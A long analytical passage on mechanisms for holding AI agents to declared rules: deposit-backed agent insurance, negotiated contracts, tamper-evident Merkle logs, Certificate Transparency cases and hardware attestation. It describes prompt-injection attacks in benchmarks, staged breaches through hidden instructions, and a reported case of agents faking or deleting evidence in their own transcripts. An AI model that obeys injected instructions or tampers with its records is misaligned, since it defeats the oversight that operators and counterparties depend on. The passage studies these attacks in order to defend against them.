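Most of the evidence on commitment devices comes from people trying to change their habits. stickK, a website that the Yale professors Dean Karlan and Ian Ayres founded in 2007 with a student, Jordan Goldberg, lets users sign contracts to reach a personal goal. Users can stake money and name a referee to check their progress reports. If they fail, the money goes to another person, a charity or an "anti-charity", an organization whose views they oppose. According to Goldberg, 78 percent of users who staked money and had a referee reached their goals, compared with 35 percent of those who staked nothing. But users chose their own terms, and someone already determined to quit smoking is more willing to bet on it, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the stake and the referee.

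Randomized trials avoid this problem by comparing people who received an offer with similar people who did not. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank clients in the Philippines a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a goal the client had chosen. Twenty-eight percent of those offered the account opened one. After a year, bank savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by about 80 percent relative to the control group.

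Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a contract to quit. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and lost it to charity if a urine test then showed nicotine. Only 11 percent signed, and the offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the pass rate among those who signed by roughly 27 points.

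Penalties can also hurt the people who choose them. In another Philippine trial, by Anett John (2020), 55 percent of those who took up a commitment savings product defaulted on it and lost money. The problem was worst among people who knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how much.

Across such studies, typically between 10 and 30 percent of people accept a commitment contract when offered one. A device can therefore work well for those who choose it and still change little overall. If companies behave similarly, voluntary stakes will cover only a minority of AI agents, probably those whose operators already watch them closely. A relying party that wants a stake would have to ask for one, for example as a condition of the supply contract. Where few operators offer deposits, the absence of one is weak evidence about an operator. Companies may accept stakes more readily than smokers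 do, however, because a company can win business by reassuring others, while a smoker who signs mainly wants to control his own behavior.

### Insurance against an agent's broken promises

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working deposit scheme for AI agents. A provider stakes money on specific promises, and a customer who proves a violation receives a fixed payout. Customers harmed by an agent currently depend largely on the provider's contract terms and goodwill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, for example, cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

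1. The provider chooses a rule from a catalogue, such as a cap on each payment, and fills in the details, including the tools that count as payment tools and the payees it allows. It sets a payout and deposits a reserve at least that large in a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The smart contract stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider can't loosen the promise without registering a new one.
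2. While the agent works, logging software records each tool call with its inputs and result. It sends signed hashes to the user's software before and after each call, and regularly writes hashes to the blockchain as well. The full record stays with the provider because it may contain private data.
3. A user who believes that the agent broke the promise files a claim and posts a bond, a smaller deposit that discourages unfounded claims. The smart contract sets the payout aside.
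4. The provider has three days to send the full record to a verifier, who checks it against the hashes and runs the rule on it.
5. If the rule finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond. A provider that sends no record, or one that does not match the hashes, loses the case.

The default judgment in step 5 prevents a provider from escaping a claim by losing an incriminating log, but it also means that a payout does not always prove a violation. The scheme relies on the provider to install the logging software correctly and on the verifier to judge honestly, and choosing a verifier is a separate problem.

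The purchasing company could adapt this scheme to its payment limit. The catalogue's payment rule sets a flat cap with no exception for approved payments, but a separate rule requires prior permission for every use of certain tools. The company could give its agent one tool for payments up to 5,000 euros and another for larger ones, and require permission for each use of the second. A further rule caps running totals, which would catch the agent if it paid a 6,000-euro invoice in two halves. The scheme cannot cover the promise never to deceive a supplier, because Hua and colleagues include only rules that a program can check.

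A provider can also retire a promise at any time and withdraw the remaining reserve after 30 days if no claim is open. This effectively gives the customer a month's notice, which is more than a plain pledge guarantees.

### What the insurance scheme detected

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on recorded runs from three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in an agent's data, such as to transfer money to an attacker. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy, and in ClawsBench they do office tasks. The researchers wrote promises for the rules that a program could check. They then counted how many of the runs with violations had at least one that the scheme found.

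They first ran this test on the records that the benchmarks' own software kept. They then changed the software for τ³-bench and ClawsBench so that the agents also produced explicit records, such as a structured entry for a customer's consent instead of a "yes" somewhere in the chat.

| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected, original records | Detected, explicit records | False alarms in clean runs |
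|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53, both times |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 51, then 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 6.7%, then 7.4% |

The overall detection rate rose from 63.6 to 79.8 percent, and the whole increase came from τ³-bench. AgentDojo supplied well over half of the violations, so the overall rate depends heavily on a benchmark where detection was fairly easy. One AgentDojo promise, for example, forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in the attack, which a real provider could hardly have known in advance. The 60 percent rate on τ³-bench is probably a better guide for a company with an ordinary written policy, although the rate should be higher for a simple payment cap.

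The labels are also imperfect. Three language models decided by majority vote which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs broke a policy. Their verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 27 of 30 sampled τ³-bench runs and 24 of 30 sampled ClawsBench runs.

More importantly, the test only measured whether the scheme recognizes a violation in a submitted record. In practice, a claimant must first notice the violation. A supplier sees its own invoices but not the payments to its competitors. If suppliers notice and report one overpayment in eight, and the scheme confirms 80 percent of those, *q* falls to 10 percent. The purchasing company would then need the 100,000-euro stake. The bank sees every payment, so it would make a better claimant than a supplier, but it would also need to know which payments had approval.

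### False alarms, small stakes and staged breaches

A false alarm penalizes an honest provider. In one AgentDojo run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife at an address he gave in the request. The scheme flagged the email because the address was missing from the structured list of permitted recipients. Hua and colleagues attribute 15 of the 22 false alarms to missing structure and the other 7 to ambiguous rules. They recommend that developers design agents to produce explicit records, which is sensible, although such records raised the number of false alarms from 20 to 22 in their own test.

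The deterrence condition shows how much this matters. If *f* is the probability that an honest declarer loses the stake anyway, the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*) × *S* > *G*.

With *q* at 79.8 percent and *f* at 7.4 percent, the stake for a gain of 10,000 euros rises only from about 12,500 to about 13,800. But an honest company would lose about 1,000 euros on average for every clean session that someone challenged, and few companies would accept this loss for a busy agent. A payment cap should cause far fewer false alarms, since each payment amount is already a number in the record.

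A stake can also be too small to deter a breach. Hua and colleagues let the provider choose the payout and the reserve, and they did not work out how large each should be. Each session allows only one payout per promise, so an agent that has broken a promise can break it again in the same session at no further cost to the provider. Users can check the remaining reserve before each session. A payout too small to deter anyone may still compensate the person who receives it.

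A more basic difficulty is that an AI company's largest decisions would require very large stakes. If releasing a model early were worth a billion dollars and the chance of forfeiture were one half, the stake would have to exceed two billion to deter the release. Patell and Guest describe the same problem for states. A sum large enough to deter a state may be politically impossible, and a sum that seems enormous today may not deter a country that powerful AI has made much richer. They suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They acknowledge that both ideas are speculative.

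Payouts also tempt people to stage breaches. A user could hide instructions in a document, trick the agent into breaking its promise, and claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever input a user gives it. That position suits a provider that wants to advertise how robust its agent is. But paying for staged breaches rewards people for attacking the agent, and a larger stake attracts more attackers.

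A provider that knows a reliable way to make its agent misbehave can also cheat, by triggering breaches in its own sessions and paying itself the reserve before real customers file claims. Hua and colleagues reply that everyone can see a drained reserve, so a provider could do this only once and would lose its reputation. But then the customer is again relying on reputation, which the deposit was supposed to supplement. One partial remedy, suggested by stickK's rules, would be to send most of a forfeited stake to a charity and only a modest share to the claimant. Neither an attacker nor the provider could then recover the full amount by staging a breach, though the claimant's share would still have to be large enough to make filing worthwhile.

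### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Agents can also bind each other without a human provider setting the terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CT-Bench, a board game for two language models. Each player crosses a four-by-four board, using up a chip of the matching colour for every square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left, or nothing if they don't reach it.

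In the version without contracts, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing enforced the promise. On average, the models failed to honour 32 percent of these promises when they fell due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the coded version, another model turned the contract into a machine-readable list of who would pay for which square. The game software made each transfer automatically, which removed most opportunities for a breach. A player who could not cover a promised transfer was penalized with a score of zero. The players' average joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

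Contracts in ordinary language did worse. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded one and 46 percent with one in ordinary language. Players apparently believed that an ordinary-language contract had settled more than it had. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish, but players with an ordinary-language contract proposed less than half as many further deals and usually cited the contract as their reason for turning deals down. Weak enforcement doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the software also made transfers automatically under these contracts when a judge model decided that the agreement covered a move.

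On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's score. A party that can manage by itself has little reason to sign, and the same may be true of a large AI company dealing with small customers. The evidence comes from only six models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Each model played against a copy of itself, mostly with one game per board and contract type.

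### Agents that read each other's code

Programs can also make commitments by showing each other their code. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) imagined each player handing the decision to a program that can first read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

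The identity test is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. FairBot, a program from 2014, instead cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that no general procedure can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. They have a language model read the opponent's code and write a program in response, which gives an approximate reading but no proof of what the opponent will do. This works only for agents whose strategy consists of readable code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that systems built with current methods may stay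 as opaque to each other as human brains are, and that even a readable agent could have secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection. The purchasing company could publish the code that enforces its payment limit for a supplier's agent to check, but that code would not show whether the language model will lie in an email.

### Whether restricted agents survive competition

A company that restricts its agent has to compete with companies that don't. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that unrestricted AI systems have an advantage, because they can behave well when that benefits them and still take profitable actions that restricted systems can't. Ao and Wu (2026) use a theoretical model to reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

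In the model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish. The others, called conditional cooperators, want to cooperate if they expect the other side to do the same, but nobody can see the other person's type. Each person picks either an agent that can only cooperate or an unrestricted one, and the choice is visible. The restricted agent is a commitment device, so a conditional cooperator who meets one knows that cooperating is safe.

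In the paper's numerical illustration, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without restricted agents, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators, but with them any share above one sixth is enough for some cooperation.

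But selfish people can exploit anyone whose agent is unable to defect. They earn more, and the model assumes that types with higher earnings become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards one sixth, and the use of restricted agents falls to zero. If people can't always see which agent the other side uses, they stop adopting restricted agents while the share of conditional cooperators is still higher. A restriction that occasionally fails makes the restricted agent more attractive to its users, so the share falls further.

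The result changes if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses a restricted agent and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Both types then earn the same, and the decline stops. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model does not determine which equilibrium a market would reach.

The purchasing company's two promises expose it to this danger to different degrees. The payment limit protects the company's own money, so competitors gain little from it except when the company occasionally misses a discount. The promise never to deceive a supplier is a greater disadvantage when rival buyers bluff, since bluffing can work. In the vending-machine test, a supplier matched a false price. But buyers and suppliers normally choose their trading partners, so the version with refusal is more realistic for this market. Suppliers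 could then favour honest buyers if they could recognize them.

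## Tamper-evident records of declarations and actions

A supplier can look at buyers' past behavior to pick out the honest ones, but each buyer keeps its own records and can edit them. Supporters of tamper-evident records argue that nobody needs to trust the declarer if it cannot change the record of what it said and did without being detected. A supplier in 2028 could then read the purchasing company's promise of January 2027, and the payments that followed, without wondering whether someone had altered them.

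### Linking the entries

A hash chain is the simplest record of this kind. For each new entry, the company computes a hash from the entry's text and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(entry *i* ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the company's log for 2027 contains these four entries, leaving out routine payments.

| Entry | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January | Declaration: no payment above 5,000 euros without the named person's approval |
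| 2 | 3 March | Payment of 8,000 euros, no approval |
| 3 | 14 June | Revised declaration: the limit is now 10,000 euros |
| 4 | 15 June | Payment of 9,000 euros, no approval |

If the company later deletes entry 2, the hashes of entries 3 and 4 change, because each depends on the hash before it. A supplier that copied *h*₄ in June can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches its copy. A single 32-byte hash therefore covers the whole history up to that point.

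The chain protects the record only once someone outside the company holds a hash, because the company has all the entries and could recompute even a long chain in seconds. Even then, the company can change the newest entry unnoticed until someone outside has copied that entry's hash. A supplier could copy the latest hash, without special software, whenever it signs a contract.

The log didn't stop the company from raising its limit in June, but it shows when the change was made. The company can't claim that the limit was already 10,000 euros in March, so the 8,000-euro payment remains a breach. The 9,000-euro payment obeys the revised limit, and a supplier that had relied on the old one learns of the change on 14 June at the earliest. Such a log would have helped in a case like that of Gateway Learning, which rewrote its privacy policy. It can also help a company that tightens its limit show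 that it did so before an accident.

### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

Checking one old entry in a hash chain means working through every entry after it, which is slow for a busy agent and may show one supplier what the company paid the others. A Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, solves both problems.

In a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the supplier an inclusion proof, which contains the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. Without seeing the other seven entries, the supplier hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

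Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Zhang (2026) built a Merkle log for AI agents and reports in *Right to History* that proofs at 10,000 entries take 448 bytes, or 14 hashes.

A second kind of proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a supplier saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends three hashes: *a* covers entries 1 to 4, *b* covers entries 5 and 6, and *c* covers entries 7 and 8. The supplier checks that

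H(*a* ‖ *b*) = old root, and H(*a* ‖ H(*b* ‖ *c*)) = new root.

If both hold, the new log begins with the same six entries as the old one, in the same order. This is a consistency proof, and it also stays short. For a log with 10 million entries, the proof needs only 24 hashes, according to Certificate Transparency's *How Log Proofs Work*.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of a log. The purchasing company might show its bank a version with the 8,000-euro payment and its suppliers a version without it. Each version has its own root and only adds entries, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds. This is called a split view, and a reader who sees only one version cannot detect it.

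Readers can compare roots to detect whether the company has shown them different logs. If the bank and a supplier hold different roots for a log of the same length, both signed by the company, they can prove misconduct to anyone. But a supplier doesn't normally talk to its customer's bank, so someone has to arrange the comparison.

Independent witnesses can check a log's consistency for everyone. Each witness stores the last root it signed for a given log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root to the new one and signs the new root only if the proof succeeds. Readers then reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. A witness does not need to read the entries, so the check takes little computation, but its signature means only that the log has one history.

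Requiring more witness signatures makes a split view harder to maintain but makes the log more likely to stall. If a reader requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2*k* signatures in total, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, an operator needs one corrupt witness to maintain a split view. With a threshold of four, it needs three, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline. The calculation assumes independent witnesses, so five witnesses that the purchasing company pays and hosts should count as one.

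### What happened with website certificates

Browsers have relied on public logs of this kind for about a decade. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, and an error at any of them can let an impostor pose as the bank. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

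Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. Several independent organizations run public Merkle logs of certificates, and many browsers now reject a certificate unless they get evidence that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the certificate is hard to use against those browsers without leaving a public trace.

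On 14 September 2015 Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorized. Google found it in Certificate Transparency logs, as *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later. Symantec had issued the certificate during internal testing, and it was valid for only a day. Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge.

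That report missed many certificates. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers found several more questionable certificates with "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little evidence to challenge the company's first count.

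It also helped that Chrome already required authorities to log "extended validation" certificates, so the one for google.com was in the log. Sleevi thought that logging Symantec's other certificates might have revealed the problem sooner. Google could also act on what it found. It announced that from June 2016 its products might show warnings for new Symantec certificates that did not follow its logging policy. A supplier that finds the 8,000-euro payment in a log has much less leverage than Google had.

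A more recent case shows that a public log does not help if nobody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare, a network company, runs a service there that translates website names into numerical addresses. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Outsiders had to point them out, and Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports before acting on a third.

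Few companies were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which operates some of the logs and sells customers a service that watches them. But its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand and had not filtered the alerts well enough. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare called the detection lucky because Fina could have left the certificates unlogged, since most programs that connect to the affected service don't check the logs.

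The purchasing company's suppliers would probably be worse at monitoring than Cloudflare. They can make the job manageable by watching for new declarations, which should appear only a few times a year, and letting the bank or an insurer monitor the payments. The suppliers would also have to insist on seeing a log entry before they accept a declaration, as browsers do with certificates. Otherwise, the company could keep awkward revisions out of the log.

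### A general standard for logged statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has extended this approach beyond certificates with an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, focuses mainly on software suppliers, who might log a list of a program's components or the result of a security test. A declared constraint would fit the same format.

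To register its payment limit, the purchasing company would sign the declaration and attach identifiers for itself (the issuer) and the agent (the subject). It would then send the declaration to a transparency service, which operates the log. The service checks the signature, applies any other admission rules it has published, adds the declaration to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, which a supplier can check later without contacting the service. The service must also log its admission rules so that an auditor can check whether it followed them.

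An issuer that changes its position registers a new statement with the same two identifiers, so a supplier can find all the statements by searching for the subject. The issuer should therefore choose a subject that covers every release of the agent. If the subject were "purchasing agent, release 3.2", a supplier searching for it would miss a less strict declaration for release 3.3.

The service does not evaluate the statements it logs. It can accept an encrypted statement, or only a statement's hash, and different issuers can log contradictory statements about the same agent. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Issuers are held accountable only if somebody reads the log and can impose a consequence. Birkholz and colleagues also leave others to decide how parties learn of new entries, so a supplier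 could overlook a revision much as Cloudflare overlooked the certificates.

SCITT is partly finished. The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, by late November the companion document on how programs talk to a transparency service had been approved but was still with the editors. Another document, on receipts, was due for a decision on 17 December. The same page listed 39 related proposals, about half of which mentioned AI or agents in their titles. They include formats for recording an agent's actions, its refusals and the approvals it received. Their number suggests strong interest but no agreement yet on a format for agents, and a company that adopts one now may have to replace it.

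### Receipts for single actions

A declaration and a log of actions are most useful when each logged action is linked to the rule that governed it. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, April 2026) proposes a way to do this. The protocol handles each action in four phases.

1. Before the agent acts, a policy gate compares the requested action with the operator's policy and allows or denies it. If it denies the action, the software signs and stores a "denied" receipt before it returns an error to the agent.
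2. If the gate allows the action, the software prepares a receipt marked "pending", with the hash of the previous receipt and the hash of the policy.
3. The action runs.
4. The software marks the receipt "completed" or "failed", adds a hash of the result, signs the receipt and appends it to a file.

The policy hash lets an auditor catch a mismatch between the published policy and the one the gate uses. Suppose the purchasing company publishes a 5,000-euro limit but sets the gate to 10,000. Every receipt then contains the hash of the 10,000-euro policy, which doesn't match the hash of the published one. The auditor needs a published copy of the policy in exactly the form the gate uses, because a sentence on a website stating the same limit will have a different hash.

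Denied receipts are also a good idea because each one is evidence that the limit was working at that moment. An ordinary payment log looks the same whether the limit blocked twenty attempts or was never switched on. Dembowski is wrong, however, to claim that the absence of a denied receipt proves that nobody consulted the policy, since an agent that never tries to overpay won't produce any denied receipts either.

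The order of the phases also leaves a gap, because the software signs and stores the receipt for an allowed action only after the action has run. A crash between the two steps could leave a payment with no receipt. Storing the pending receipt before the payment would fix this.

Dembowski admits several weaknesses. Anyone who holds the signing key and can write to the file can replace the entire history with a new one that passes every check. Someone who steals the key can forge receipts. The built-in check that runs inside the agent's process shows only that the records agree with each other, so it cannot detect that an attacker has replaced them all. An agent can bypass the gate if it can start a new chain of receipts without attaching a policy.

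The proposed remedies for a rewritten history all rely on an outside party. The operator can regularly publish summaries of the chain in an external log or on a blockchain, or a separate service can co-sign every receipt, so that a forger needs two keys. Co-signing works much like the witness signatures described above, except that the service signs individual receipts instead of the root of a whole log.

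The protocol is one person's draft, not a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and the IETF had not endorsed this one. The April version expired on 22 October 2026.

TrustTrack, Li's 2025 protocol, is an earlier design that combines most of these parts. Each log entry likewise carries the hash of the agent's published policy. Entries can also refer to the previous and next agents in a chain of work, so an investigator could follow one task across several companies. Li did not test the design, and left open who would set standards for policies and who would resolve disputes.

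### Where to publish the root

Each of these logs needs an anchor, a place outside the operator's control where the log's latest root is regularly published. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares five options, including having no anchor. Another option is a timestamping authority, a company that signs each hash it receives together with the time of receipt.

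| Anchor | Whom or what a reader must trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event | Does it survive the operator's failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | Not applicable | Zero | No |
| Signed summary | The signing key | Whose keys count | Negligible | If someone else has a copy |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low | If others hold copies |
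| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low | If others hold copies |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Nothing | Medium | The root does |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour the blockchain for disputes between organizations that never agreed on a neutral party. They reached this ranking by argument, without testing the five options against each other. The ranking somewhat overstates the blockchain's advantage over a transparency log. Witness signatures would reduce how much users must trust the log's operator, and blockchain users still need the company to announce elsewhere which account belongs to it.

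The purchasing company and its suppliers already sign contracts, so they can name a log in those contracts. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler in such a case. A blockchain makes more sense when an agent deals with strangers.

They did test their own recorder, which stores eight kinds of information about each action, including the request, the policy check, any human approval and the result. They built it in five versions, starting with a plain log and adding in turn a structured format, a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain anchor. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions and counted how often each version detected the change.

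| Kind of tampering | Plain or structured log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain's 90 percent means that it caught changes at nine positions out of ten. It missed only changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose them. An attacker would choose that entry, so 90 percent is not the chance of catching a real attacker. The perfect scores mostly confirm that the software does what the mathematics implies. The bottom row is more informative because it shows that even a well-built log offers no protection against a split view until its operator publishes the root.

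The protection adds little overhead. The median time to record an event was 47.6 microseconds in the full version, compared with 20.3 for the plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The recorder closes a batch and prepares the blockchain transaction after every hundred events, so about one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, which is still far less time than a payment takes.

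Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These are estimates by Bindschaedler and colleagues, who measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. Smaller batches cost more but shorten the time during which an attacker could alter entries before the recorder anchors them. At one event per second, reducing the batch size from 100 to 10 shortens that time from 100 seconds to 10 and raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

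A root on a blockchain does not preserve the entries. If the company loses its payment records and nobody else has a copy, the root proves only that some log existed. The company must also be able to show one payment without showing them all, because its suppliers compete with each other. The recorder therefore encrypts each event with a separate key. An auditor looking into three payments receives three keys and can't derive the others. But each batch also has a master key, and a court that obtained it could read every event in the batch.

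### Who writes the entries

An anchor fixes the text of an entry only from the moment the operator publishes the root. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that a compromised logging system could discard the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, which would pass every later check. The anchor also shows only the latest time at which an entry could have been written. The purchasing company could delay logging the 8,000-euro payment until it had logged the higher limit of 14 June, and the log would then show the two in the wrong order. The bank's statement would show the payment's true date. An action that the company never logs is a harder problem, because checking that entries are unaltered does not show whether every action was logged.

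The agent itself may also interfere with the record. Brömme cites the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, into a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented the agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts of their own work. Anchored hashes would have exposed later changes to anything the system had already captured. To stop an agent from faking entries in the first place, the operator has to run the recorder where the agent can't reach it.

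Zhang's log for AI agents does this. It runs on the user's computer, in a component that the agent can use only through a limited set of commands. Zhang argues that this prevents the agent from altering past entries. The median time per action was under 1.3 milliseconds, which is slower than the Flight Recorder but fast enough for payments.

The design does not protect against a person with full control of the computer, who can stop the recorder, edit the stored data and rebuild the Merkle tree. That is acceptable for someone checking their own agent, but not for the purchasing company's suppliers, because the person with full control works for the company whose promise they want to check. Zhang concludes that protecting against the computer's owner would require publishing the roots elsewhere and running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running.

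## Hardware attestation of the software an agent runs

The purchasing company could write a small payment program that refuses any payment above 5,000 euros unless the named person has approved it, and publish the source code. The bank and the suppliers could then read the exact rule, but they couldn't tell whether the company runs that program or a copy without the check. Supporters of attestation argue that a declaration is worth more when those relying on it can confirm that the software meant to enforce it is actually running.

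Hardware attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a TEE as shielding the program from the operating system and even from the hardware's owner, and keeping its data encrypted in memory. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud providers rent them out as "confidential computing". The most relevant feature for a supplier is that a TEE can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded.

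### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the IETF's general architecture for this process, called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). It divides the work among several roles, which could fit the payment program as follows.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The server running the payment program |
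| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurement | A firm that compiles the published source code |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | A security company that the bank trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The bank |

1. When the server loads the payment program, the hardware computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
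2. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with its attestation key, a private key that should never leave the chip. The signed package is the evidence.
4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's endorsement to check the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference value. It then signs a result.
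5. The bank applies its own policy to the result. It might, for example, accept payment orders only from a server whose result is less than an hour old.

A measurement of the payment program is of little use if the operating system underneath can alter the program. Each layer therefore measures the next one before starting it, from the code built into the chip up to the program itself. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of it.

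The nonce stops the company from replaying old evidence, because the hardware must have signed after the verifier chose it. But the hardware may have taken the measurement long before, when the server started, and the server's state can change immediately after the check. An attestation in December also doesn't show what software was running when a payment was made in March. A bank that wants assurance about every payment has to request evidence regularly throughout the year.

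The verifier's result can reach a supplier in two ways. In the RATS passport model, the company obtains a signed result and shows it to each supplier. In the background-check model, the company sends raw evidence to a supplier, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model is more convenient for a company with hundreds of suppliers, but it may let the company choose a lenient verifier. Suppliers should therefore accept results only from verifiers they would have chosen themselves.

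If the company supplies the reference value and nobody else can reproduce it, a match shows only that the company runs some program that it named. Outsiders should therefore be able to compile the published source code and get the same hash. This requires a reproducible build, a procedure that always turns the same source code into an identical file.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, tool calls or responses and block those that break a rule. A developer who offers an agent online can claim to use a guardrail, but users can't see whether the claim is true, and the developer may be unwilling to prove it by revealing the agent's instructions.

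Their system places the guardrail in a public wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts. The developer's agent enters afterwards as secret data, so it stays private and is not part of the measurement. When a user sends a message *x* and the agent gives a response *r*, the TEE signs a document that contains the wrapper's measurement *m* and the hash

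*d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*).

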